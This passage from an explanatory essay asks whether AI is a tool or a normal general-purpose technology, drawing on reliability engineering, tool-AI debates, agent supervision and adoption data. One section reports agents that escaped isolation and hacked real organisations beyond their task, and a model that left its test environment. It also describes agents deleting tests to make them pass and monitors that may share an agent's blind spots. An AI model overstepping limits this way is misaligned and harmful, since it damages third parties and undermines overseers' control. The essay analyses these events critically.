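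In another test, the researchers simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the agreement between models may have been correct, since some applicants may have been unqualified for any of the jobs. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected couldn't count on independent decisions from the other 19 firms.

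The most useful check is therefore often something other than a language model. Ordinary code can recalculate a price that a chatbot quotes, and engineers can run a program that a model writes. These checks can also have faults, but they are less likely to fail on the same cases as the model.

### How low a failure rate can tests confirm?

Monroe's engineers keep adding checks until the measured failure rate meets the specification. This works only if they can measure a rate that low. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, studied software for systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, where the acceptable chance of failure can be one in a billion over ten hours. A system that barely meets this standard fails about once in ten billion hours, so seeing one failure would take more than a million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

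Assuming independent failures to get around this can make the estimated risk far too low. In one of their examples, three versions of a program run once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. The chance that at least two versions fail together during an hour is about one in 100 million if the failures are independent, but could be as high as about one in 100 if they aren't.

A feasible amount of testing may not show whether two versions of a program fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and both fail together once in 100,000 hours. After a year of testing, the engineers will most likely have seen no joint failures. If they take this as evidence of independence and multiply the two failure rates, their estimate of the joint failure rate will be more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove independence for fairly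 unreliable software but can't establish it for the most reliable software.

AI developers can test quickly because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a simulated warehouse can run faster than a real one. About three million tests without a failure would give them 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in a million. That may be enough for many jobs, though not for an aircraft.

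The tests still have to resemble real use, and there has to be a way to check each answer. In the anti-missile experiment, a trusted program checked the answers. Nobody has a trusted program that can check three million pieces of legal advice, and a language model used instead may make the same errors as the system being tested and so fail to catch them.

### Tasks that nobody can fully describe

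Monroe's best example was a self-driving car. As he described Mobileye's design, the car has three separate systems for detecting obstacles, based on a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The car acts to avoid a collision if any of them predicts one. If each system misses an obstacle with probability p, and their misses are independent, all three miss it with probability p³. Independence is more plausible here than for three language models reading the same text, because fog that blinds a camera has much less effect on radar. Monroe expected most of the remaining failures to come from the places where the systems connect.

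Manheim, who had discussed safety at length with people at Mobileye, thought Monroe had misunderstood the company's guarantee. Its method, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is designed to ensure that the car isn't responsible for a crash, which makes crashes much less likely but doesn't rule them out. Manheim argued that a guarantee of this kind needs complete models of the domain and of the ways things can go wrong. Engineers can at least attempt this for a road, where they can describe vehicles, distances, speeds and braking. Manheim didn't think anyone could do it for an AI that might take on any kind of work.

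Even experienced engineers overlook ways a system can fail. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single type of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Monroe replied that developers could restrict the model to tasks that meet the condition. An authorised user would give it a prompt, it would return something a person could read, and engineers would check the result, ideally in a simulation. Manheim agreed that people could in principle build such checks for individual tasks, though he expected the work to become unwieldy quickly. But he didn't think a model restricted this way could be an AGI, because nobody can define in advance all the outputs they would want from one.

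Monroe pointed to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He considered it general because it could sometimes write a correct program for a task it had never seen, even though it could only produce text. He conceded that his restricted systems would be less general than people, and that his detector for unfamiliar inputs would make them narrower still. But he thought the method could scale to designing an entire computer chip or a medium-sized airliner.

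Chip design supports Monroe's argument, because engineers can simulate a chip and compare its output with what it should calculate. An airliner is harder to check, because engineers can simulate only the loads they think of, and the aircraft in Knight and Leveson's example probably passed its tests. Advice to a company on whether to enter a new market may have no reliable check until years later. Manheim's objection therefore allows for a great deal of useful AI, including much of programming, but rules out a general guarantee.

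### Agents in 2026

Monroe's conditions described many AI products in 2023 reasonably well. GPT-4 kept nothing between requests unless a developer sent the earlier text again. Companies now also sell agents that work on one task for hours, run programs and search the internet.

An agent's weights usually stay frozen while people use it, but developers release new models every few months, and a failure rate measured on the old model may not apply to the new one. The rate may also change if users start giving the same model different work. Engineers can handle both problems by repeating the tests, as they would after a major change to ordinary software.

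Agents don't fit the condition about memory nearly as well. To finish a long task, an agent needs a record of what it has done, so its input at step 40 includes the results of the previous 39 steps. If each step has a 0.08% chance of error, as with three independent checks, the chance of at least one error over 50 steps is about 4%. If the rate is 1% per step, as when one error in ten defeats every check, the chance is about 40%. An agent can notice and correct some of its mistakes, for example when a program it wrote doesn't run. But a mistake it misses can cause others, because every later step builds on it.

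Developers could split the work into short tasks and give each to a fresh copy of the model. A commenter on Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), an essay against halting AI research, proposed dividing a very capable system into a billion such copies, each knowing only its own task. Another reader objected that a model trained on much of the internet knows a lot beyond its task. The first commenter answered that the copies would still know nothing about what had happened since training. Using fresh copies would help prevent errors from building up, but all the copies would have the same weights and therefore the same blind spots. Any notes one copy leaves for the next are also a form of memory and can pass on its mistakes.

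The commenter on Manheim's 2024 essays also assumed that no competent engineer would let unfiltered messages reach a model with real authority. Yet many agents read emails and web pages written by strangers, and some developers have several agents split a job and report to one another. One misleading document can then cause errors in all of them at once. Attempts to isolate agents can also fail. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be kept apart exchanged messages.

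An engineer could fairly answer that companies should build agents differently. Monroe expected most companies to do so, because he thought less restricted designs would perform measurably worse. So far this prediction looks wrong. Companies give agents memory and internet access to make them more useful, even though this also makes failure rates harder to measure.

Businesses can still meet most of Monroe's conditions when the job is narrow. For example, a company can have a model read each invoice with a fresh prompt and use ordinary code to check that the amounts add up. The same company would find it much harder to measure the failure rate of an agent that negotiates with suppliers, remembers past deals and decides whom to pay.

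## The argument that AI is a tool that acts only for its user

A company can let an AI agent negotiate with suppliers and decide whom to pay, and still call it a tool, because the company gave it the job and can switch it off. On this view, an unreliable agent can do damage, as a drill with a loose bit can, but it doesn't want anything.

A tool, in the strict sense, produces effects only when a person uses it for their own purpose. Drills and engines have injured many people through accidents and misuse, but people have never had to take back control from them. If AI is also a tool, and whatever keeps drills under control applies to AI too, its harms should also come from accidents and misuse.

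People who call AI "just a tool" often conflate three claims: that AI has no aims of its own, that people will choose to build it as a tool, and that the user is responsible for any harm. Each claim can be true without the others. A company could build an AI that has no aims of its own but acts without asking anyone. A dog does have aims of its own, yet its owner may have to pay for a bite she never wanted.

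### From hammers to coding agents

Six examples show how the strict definition relates to aims and responsibility:

| Example | Does it act only when a person applies it? | Does it have aims of its own? | Who usually answers for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | No | The user, or the maker if the head flies off |
| Thermostat | No, it turns on the heating while the household sleeps | No, someone sets the temperature | The owner, installer or maker |
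| Autopilot | No, it corrects the aircraft's course between the pilot's commands | No, the pilot sets the course | The airline, crew or maker |
| Guard dog | No | Yes, such as getting food | The owner |
| Hired contractor | No | Yes, such as getting paid | The contractor, and sometimes the client |
| Coding agent | No, it takes many steps after a single request | Disputed | Unsettled: the user, the company that deploys it or the developer |

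Of these examples, only the hammer meets the definition, because the others can act unattended. But people don't generally fear thermostats, so acting unattended can't be the only source of danger. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, and its owner expects both. An autopilot has more options, but engineers have specified what it should do in each mode. A coding agent can run almost any command on the computer it works on, and its user finds out which commands it chose by watching or by reading the record afterwards.

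A programmer who asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass wants it to repair the program, but the agent could delete the test instead. A human contractor would know what she meant and would expect to lose her business if he cheated. The agent has probably learned from human writing what people usually mean, but it has no business to lose, so she has to trust its training or check the result. A carpenter doesn't have this problem with a hammer, because the carpenter decides where each blow lands.

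If the agent deletes the test, it does something its user would object to, even though its only goal is the one she gave it. So an AI with no aims of its own can still cause harm that nobody intended, and the harm can be greater when the AI can take a wider range of actions.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

The best-known case for building AI as a tool comes from Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity that expected advanced AI to be an agent and wanted to work out how to give it a goal that people could live with. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from building such an agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its design.

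He preferred something like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can ask for another or ignore them all.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by what each does after calculating the best action. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a set of data. The tool then displays that action, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries it out. Programmers can leave out the execution if they can separate it from the calculation.

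Karnofsky's main evidence was that practically every program written by 2012 could run as a tool, and most did. This is a reference-class argument with a base rate close to 100%. But few of those programs could have done much as agents, so the record is weak evidence of what people choose once they have the option. Karnofsky also had an intuition, though not a highly confident one, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any of them.

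Karnofsky answered the objection that a tool might do something dangerous to collect more data by saying that a tool takes its data as fixed and can only suggest, openly, how people might collect more. Another objection was that an AI able to improve its own code would have to be an agent, but he thought the self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool. He granted that people might build agents to gain power over rivals, but concluded that this called for security measures to stop them.

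A tool can still mislead its user through what it displays. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, repeats a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary may leave out a plan's worst consequence or present the plan in the most attractive light. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, argues that the best plan may be to run the AI as an agent, because a user who asks for the best plan wants one that makes good use of everything she controls, including the AI. She could refuse, but then the design protects her only while she is willing to reject good advice.

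Language models support Karnofsky's point that programmers can separate the two steps. A model only produces text, and nothing happens to the user's files unless another program carries out what the text describes. But that program can be very short, and if one developer leaves it out, another can add it without retraining the model.

### Services in place of agents

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, offered a fuller picture of advanced AI without a central agent, which he called comprehensive AI services. Many systems would each perform a kind of task, such as translating or designing equipment, and some would develop new services. Together they could do anything an AGI could. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference on doing good effectively, he said that agents "are not central, they are products".

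Drexler used translation as an example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. A translation system benefits from knowing a great deal about the world, but its job is to turn one text into another, and the job ends when the translation is done. Drexler thought AI research could work the same way. AI systems could do more and more of the work of building better ones without any single AI rewriting itself, while people set the goals and monitored the results without taking part in the fastest steps. He argued that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling extra value, and that competition would give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

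Four years later, Drexler compared the report with what had happened. He had imagined a specialised system for each service, and instead a single language model could translate, summarise and write code. He still thought the services model fitted fairly well, since companies were adapting language models to particular tasks. But he conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them. A model without goals of its own could readily be prompted to act like an agent with goals.

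Drexler warned in his report that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and he never claimed that the services would be safe in everyone's hands. The report is better evidence that people could get most of the benefits of AI without general agents than that they will be content without them.

### Models as cultural technologies

A more recent argument is about what language models are, regardless of what people build with them. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) called the discussion of models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They see a large model as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and they compare it to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies.

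One of them, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, explained the idea in a note on his website. People pass ideas to each other through some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration, and a cultural technology changes how they do this, as printing did. Shalizi (2025) considers language models less like minds than like a new form of information retrieval. For example, someone who asks a model how to fix a dripping tap gets an answer that draws on what thousands of people have written about taps. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) took the same view in *AI as Social Technology* and denied that large models are becoming agents with their own motives.

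This explains how a model can contain so much knowledge without having had any aim of acquiring it. It supports the claim that AI has no aims of its own, but it doesn't make AI a tool in the strict sense of something a person picks up and applies, because nobody uses a market that way. A bank run can ruin depositors who all wanted the bank to survive, and the staff of a bureaucracy can go on enforcing a rule that most of them dislike. If AI belongs with markets and bureaucracies, people should expect it to have large effects that no user chose.

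The comparison also suits a model better than an agent. A library doesn't carry out the instructions in its books. Once a developer connects a model to a program that runs commands, the combined system can look up how to delete files and then delete them. The model may still be a cultural technology, but people also have to worry about what the system does.

### Gwern's case that agents will win

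In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", the pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks people won't stick with tools even if tools are safer. "Want" in the title stands for pressure from users and competitors. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

It starts from the idea that people want results more than advice. A driver, for example, wants directions only as a means of arriving. This is clearly true of chores, but people keep some decisions for themselves even when an expert could make them. Someone who hires an architect may still insist on choosing the kitchen. Drexler's doubt about handing over strategic decisions fits such cases.

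Gwern adds that people slow the work down, and that this matters more as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a report and a manager takes one minute to approve it. Skipping her approval would save a tenth of the time. If a new model prepares the report a hundred times faster, the whole job takes about 65 seconds, including the 60 she spends approving it. Skipping her approval would then make the job 12 times faster. High-speed trading firms can't tolerate many such delays, which is one reason losses at the firm Knight Capital mounted before people could work out what had gone wrong.

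The arithmetic is correct, but it includes only time. A minute of the manager's attention is worthwhile if it prevents one disastrous payment a year. A company can also let an agent act freely within set limits, as trading firms do with their programs, which makes it much less worrying, though it is still an agent.

The next premise is that people get worse at checking AI's work as AI improves. Gwern's evidence comes from "advanced chess", in which people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

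In *What Will Transformers Transform?* (March 2023), the roboticist Brooks took the opposite view. He listed successful AI systems that have a person in the loop, from translation to hospital robots that call a remote operator when they can't proceed. He included chess, saying that a human expert with a program plays better than any program alone. The two accounts can't both be right about chess in 2023. Gwern describes in more detail how the human's role shrank, but neither cites match results.

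Brooks asked ChatGPT how to adapt a program he had worked on for over 30 years to a new type of Mac processor. It gave a complete and confident answer that was right for the old processor but not the new one. He noticed the mistake because he had been using that method for more than a decade. A beginner might well have followed the advice, so having a person in the loop helps only if that person knows enough to spot such mistakes.

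Gwern also observes that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, but says only that it is unclear whether pilots make flying safer on balance. Accident records don't show that aircraft would be safer without pilots, because they leave out the accidents that pilots prevent.

The most original premise is that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful. An AI that can choose what to study next learns more from each example than one that takes whatever data it receives. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and trying positions that had never appeared in human games. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer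 questions.

The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it covers performance but not safety. Gwern also uses "action" broadly. Choosing which photograph to study next counts as an action, but it doesn't give an AI access to anyone's bank account. Drexler thinks language models weaken this premise, since they acquired broad knowledge from text without acting in the world. Gwern, however, argues that much of that text records people pursuing goals, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to imitate agents. Both seem right, which suggests that developers don't need an agent to create a capable model but can easily turn the model into one.

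Gwern also doubts that Google Maps is a tool. Its recommendations change the traffic it measures, and Google probably tests different versions to see which people use most. YouTube is a clearer case. Its recommendation system used to predict which video a viewer would watch next. YouTube replaced it with one that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk, one of the engineers called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". A viewer still chooses every video, but the system serves the company's purpose as well as the viewer's.

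The conclusion follows if just some people choose agents and outcompete those who don't. Gwern concedes that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once could slow or stop this. The argument therefore predicts a lasting pressure to build agents, but not whether people will resist it.

### How closely people supervise agents

So far, people seem to be giving in to the pressure, at least in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes the previous October. The median was about 45 seconds.

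The Decoder reported that new users of Claude Code let it take every action without approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that these experienced users also interrupted it somewhat more often. They had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble.

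The agent also paused to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post on the study. That is a good sign, since a system that asks is easier to control. But this helps only when the model can detect its own uncertainty, so an agent that has confidently misread the request won't ask.

In August 2026, Anthropic went further and announced that Claude Code would soon stop asking for approval at every step by default on most paid plans. In October it extended the change to most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check now reviews each action and blocks risky ones, leaving the agent to look for another route. The company says the check caught more dangerous commands than people did in its tests. If so, Gwern was right that people make poor checkers. But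 if the check relies on a model similar to the agent, the two may make the same mistakes, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

Use of coding agents is growing quickly. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that the proportion of projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. These figures come from the company that sells Claude Code, and they mostly concern work that people can test and undo. Hospitals and banks may take much longer to delegate the same amount of work.

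### What Americans compare AI to

How closely people supervise AI may depend partly on what they think it is. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 people in the United States to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. After discarding invalid answers, including 276 that resembled ChatGPT's, they sorted most of the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups.

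Tools, such as calculators and Swiss Army knives, made up about 10% of the answers, about the same share as brains and slightly more than search engines, at 9%. Only 0.5% of people called AI a thief. The share who chose a tool didn't change significantly, but comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less common.

The researchers also scored every answer automatically. To measure how human-like an answer made AI seem, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%, implied warmth rose by 41%, and implied competence fell by 8%. People whose metaphors were warmer or implied more competence trusted AI more and were more willing to use it, though the survey can't show that the metaphor caused the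 trust.

Cheng and colleagues worry that people who think of AI as a friend or a genie will rely on it too much, and suggest that "tool" may be more accurate. That was sensible advice about the chatbots of 2024, but it is less obviously good for agents, because someone who thinks of an agent as a calculator may give it passwords that she would never give to a newly hired assistant.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

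Some writers think AI has already stopped behaving like a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites OpenAI's o1 model, which left its test environment to repair a broken test. The page argues that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven, and that developers can't produce docile tools just by wanting them.

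The incidents of 2026 were much more serious. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. People usually know what their tools have done, but according to OpenAI's report, the company found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. By then Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

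On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests in a full simulation, where no real organisation was at risk. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

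Defenders of the tool view can reply that people caused all of these incidents. Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests. In the Hugging Face case, people had set the agents to work on hacking and failed to contain them. In the British tests, people had turned off the safeguards. On this view, the incidents resemble a factory accident in which someone left a guard off a machine. Both companies responded much as a factory would, by pausing some of the work and tightening controls.

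The reply explains how the agents could reach real systems, but not why they attacked targets that nobody had chosen. They could have done so without aims of their own, because an agent whose task is to break into computers may treat every computer it can reach as part of the exercise. METR thought the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them, which fits a system pursuing the score its developers had set.

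The incidents are therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI acts only when a person uses it for their own purposes. They are much weaker evidence that AI has aims unrelated to the ones people give it. They occurred in hacking tests, so they don't show how often an agent exceeds its instructions when it books a flight or edits a spreadsheet. The gap between the two OpenAI models suggests that better agents won't automatically stay within their instructions, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

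### Who answers for the harm

If AI can act in ways its user didn't choose or foresee, it is hard to argue that the user alone is responsible. The user of a coding agent writes the request, but the developer trained the model, and another company may have decided which files the agent can open. Even for simple products, such as a kettle that explodes, the law doesn't put all the blame on the user.

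Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose dropping the tool comparison and treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that AI already screens job applicants, decides on loans and selects the information people see, with little human involvement, and that laws written for products don't address the combined effect on who holds power. They don't claim that these systems are conscious or should count as persons.

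Not all of their examples support such a large change. A bank that lets a program decide on loans has chosen to do so and can reverse that choice. Calling the program an actor might even help the bank shift blame. The proposal makes more sense for effects that no single organisation chose, such as the repeated rejections in Kim and colleagues' simulated job market.

Courts can assign responsibility for harm caused by an AI system without deciding whether the system has aims. They can make an owner pay for a dog's bite without studying the dog's motives, and under the EU's new Product Liability Directive they can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective AI system without establishing whether the system wanted anything. Hugging Face couldn't use the directive, however, because companies can't claim under it.

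## The argument that AI is a normal general-purpose technology

Legislators need years to change a liability law, and courts need years more to settle what it means. That may be quick enough if AI transforms the economy slowly, and the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan expect the transformation to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, but their forecast rests mainly on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies:

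1. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, computers and the internet.
2. Those technologies took decades to transform the economy, because people had to build products with them and reorganise their work.
3. AI does not differ from them in whatever made them slow.

So AI's effects will spread over decades, and people will have time to keep it under control by ordinary means, such as regulation, audits and better security.

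Kapoor and Narayanan call AI "normal" in a sense that includes electricity, and they expect AI's effects to be profound. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps far more intelligent than people. They also limit how far ahead they look. They argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for an industrial world, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile.

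### Why earlier technologies spread slowly

In this account, a technology goes through several stages. Inventors develop new methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor that suggests the next line. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products, and use spreads further as organisations, habits and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so speeding up one may shorten the whole process only slightly. Suppose a new kind of medical AI takes two years to invent, three to turn into a product and 15 to spread through hospitals. If AI made the invention ten times faster, the whole process would take 18.2 years instead of 20.

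The main historical example is electricity. Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the work of Paul David, who found that the productivity gains didn't show up in the statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. At first, factory owners who installed electric power gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more freedom and hiring and training them differently. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to experiment.

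Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier helped to compile about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old methods, and they found none that used transformers. One reason is that a complex model can fail in ways that nobody notices during testing. The health-records company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it had been "predicting" some cases that doctors had already found.

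The risk of serious mistakes also slows the improvement of the technology itself. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because mistakes on public roads can kill people.

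Electricity, computers and the internet make up a very small reference class. By Hesse's standard, listing what they have in common with AI would do little to justify an inference about AI. But Kapoor and Narayanan also name a cause, which is that organisations had to change before they benefited from the technology. Hospitals and law firms aren't obviously easier to reorganise than factories were. A critic therefore has to show either that AI can spread without much reorganisation, or that it can do a great deal before it happens.

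### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) tries to show both. The project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. It argues that Kapoor and Narayanan looked at the most cautious users of AI, but that the most aggressive users will set the pace.

A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the tool to its computers and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask whether anything looks wrong. Scott Alexander, a doctor who helped write the reply, reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly. The hospital doesn't have to approve it and may not know about it. Some patients ask the chatbot instead of a doctor.

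The AI Futures Project thinks AI could be adopted quickly because it resembles a human assistant. Few doctors could have installed and run the statistical models of the 2010s on their own, but anyone who can ask a colleague a question can ask a chatbot. Some organisations also release products before they are safe. In 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and posted abuse for hours. Its owner briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

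Kapoor and Narayanan responded in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They consider a second opinion a sensible use of AI, because even an unreliable model can help catch errors. The doctor still makes the decision and can still be sued for malpractice if it is wrong. That is a reasonable answer as long as she really is the one deciding. But she may check the model's advice less carefully after it has been right a hundred times, and no survey would record the change.

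Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they changed how the rest of the factory worked. Similarly, a lawyer can use AI to draft a contract in half the time and still wait weeks for the other side to reply. The guide adds that in competitive fields such as law, faster work may only lead both sides to produce more of it. However, new firms can organise their work around AI from the start, and competition from them may force older firms to change sooner.

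The two sides also disagree about whose adoption matters. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that people focus too much on AI companies and not enough on the other companies that have to work out how to use AI. The AI Futures Project is most concerned with adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. Its example is the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in 2025. Journalists noticed that the formula behind them matched what four popular chatbots recommended when people asked for a tariff policy. The government denied using AI, and nobody has shown that it did. But if it did, a few minutes with a chatbot affected most of the world's trade, and a survey of how many hours people spend with AI would not have captured it.

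### What the adoption figures measure

In August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). By that measure, it has spread much faster than personal computers, which took three years to reach 20%.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that most of these people used it rarely. The same study estimated that generative AI assisted 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week when averaged over all workers. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, which implies that people got about 25% more done while using AI. The comparison with computers also leaves out cost. A family that had spent a large sum on a computer had already decided to use it, whereas anyone can try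 a chatbot for free.

The comparison also has critics on the other side. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), thinks AI should be compared with social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years, not decades. She also points out that a survey of adults leaves out companies that build AI into their own systems. Both objections are fair. Hours of use measure how much work AI assists, not how much depends on the result.

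Another popular statistic is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. According to the guide in AI as Normal Technology, it took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Growth therefore slowed from about 50 million new users a month to about eight million. The first users were curious people, and two months was too short for anyone to reorganise their work. The slowdown doesn't show that growth stopped, since hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots by September 2025.

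The AI Futures Project and the guide cite surveys that seem to describe different worlds:

| Finding | Cited as evidence of | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions | Fast adoption | How often they used it, and whether it changed the treatment |
| About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023 | Slow adoption | Other medical questions that doctors asked |
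| 79% of legal professionals used AI, up from 19% a year earlier | Fast adoption | Which tasks they used it for |
| 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week | Fast adoption | Whether it influenced any decisions |
| Under 1% of ChatGPT's users chose a "thinking" model on any given day, almost a year after its release | Slow adoption | What happened once OpenAI chose the model for them |

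The last finding fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument less well than it appears to. Almost nobody was selecting a thinking model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically when a question seems to need it. Use of thinking models rose sharply, although users hadn't learned anything or changed their habits. A developer can therefore remove some obstacles to diffusion overnight, but not others, such as the need to reorganise a hospital.

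The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. Both percentages come from answers to the same Census Bureau question. If the share kept rising by four points every eight months, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. That would be faster than electricity spread, but the share doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI or whether the firm has changed how it works.

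Programming is a good place to look for larger effects, since programmers took up AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match. One likely explanation is that writing code was never the slowest part of the job. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect this result, although releases may catch up as teams learn to work differently.

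The wider economy hadn't changed much by the spring of 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about AI's dangers, accepted their view of its economic effects. American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures fit both a slow general-purpose technology and the early years of a fast one, so they can't yet show which kind AI is.

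### AI that speeds up AI research

Electric light may have helped engineers work later, but no earlier technology could invent its own successor. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years of 2025, and considers this its biggest disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan. AI companies are lightly regulated and unusually good at using AI, so they face few of the obstacles that slow its adoption in hospitals.

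Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to different views of where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, researchers build a superhuman AI inside a company, in relative isolation. In Kapoor and Narayanan's account, each advance has to become a product that people use before anyone learns enough to make the next one.

Self-driving cars seem to support Kapoor and Narayanan, but the AI Futures Project replies that driving doesn't inherently take decades to learn. A teenager learns in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. Existing AI systems needed far more experience than a person does, but if developers make AI learn more from each example, it will need less real-world practice. Teenagers have already spent many years watching things move, which makes the comparison less striking, but a future AI could also start with knowledge from other tasks.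 The reply shows that AI could learn such tasks faster, but not that developers know how to make this happen.

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much research AI does. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its products and systems in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and it benefits from high ratings because it sells Claude.

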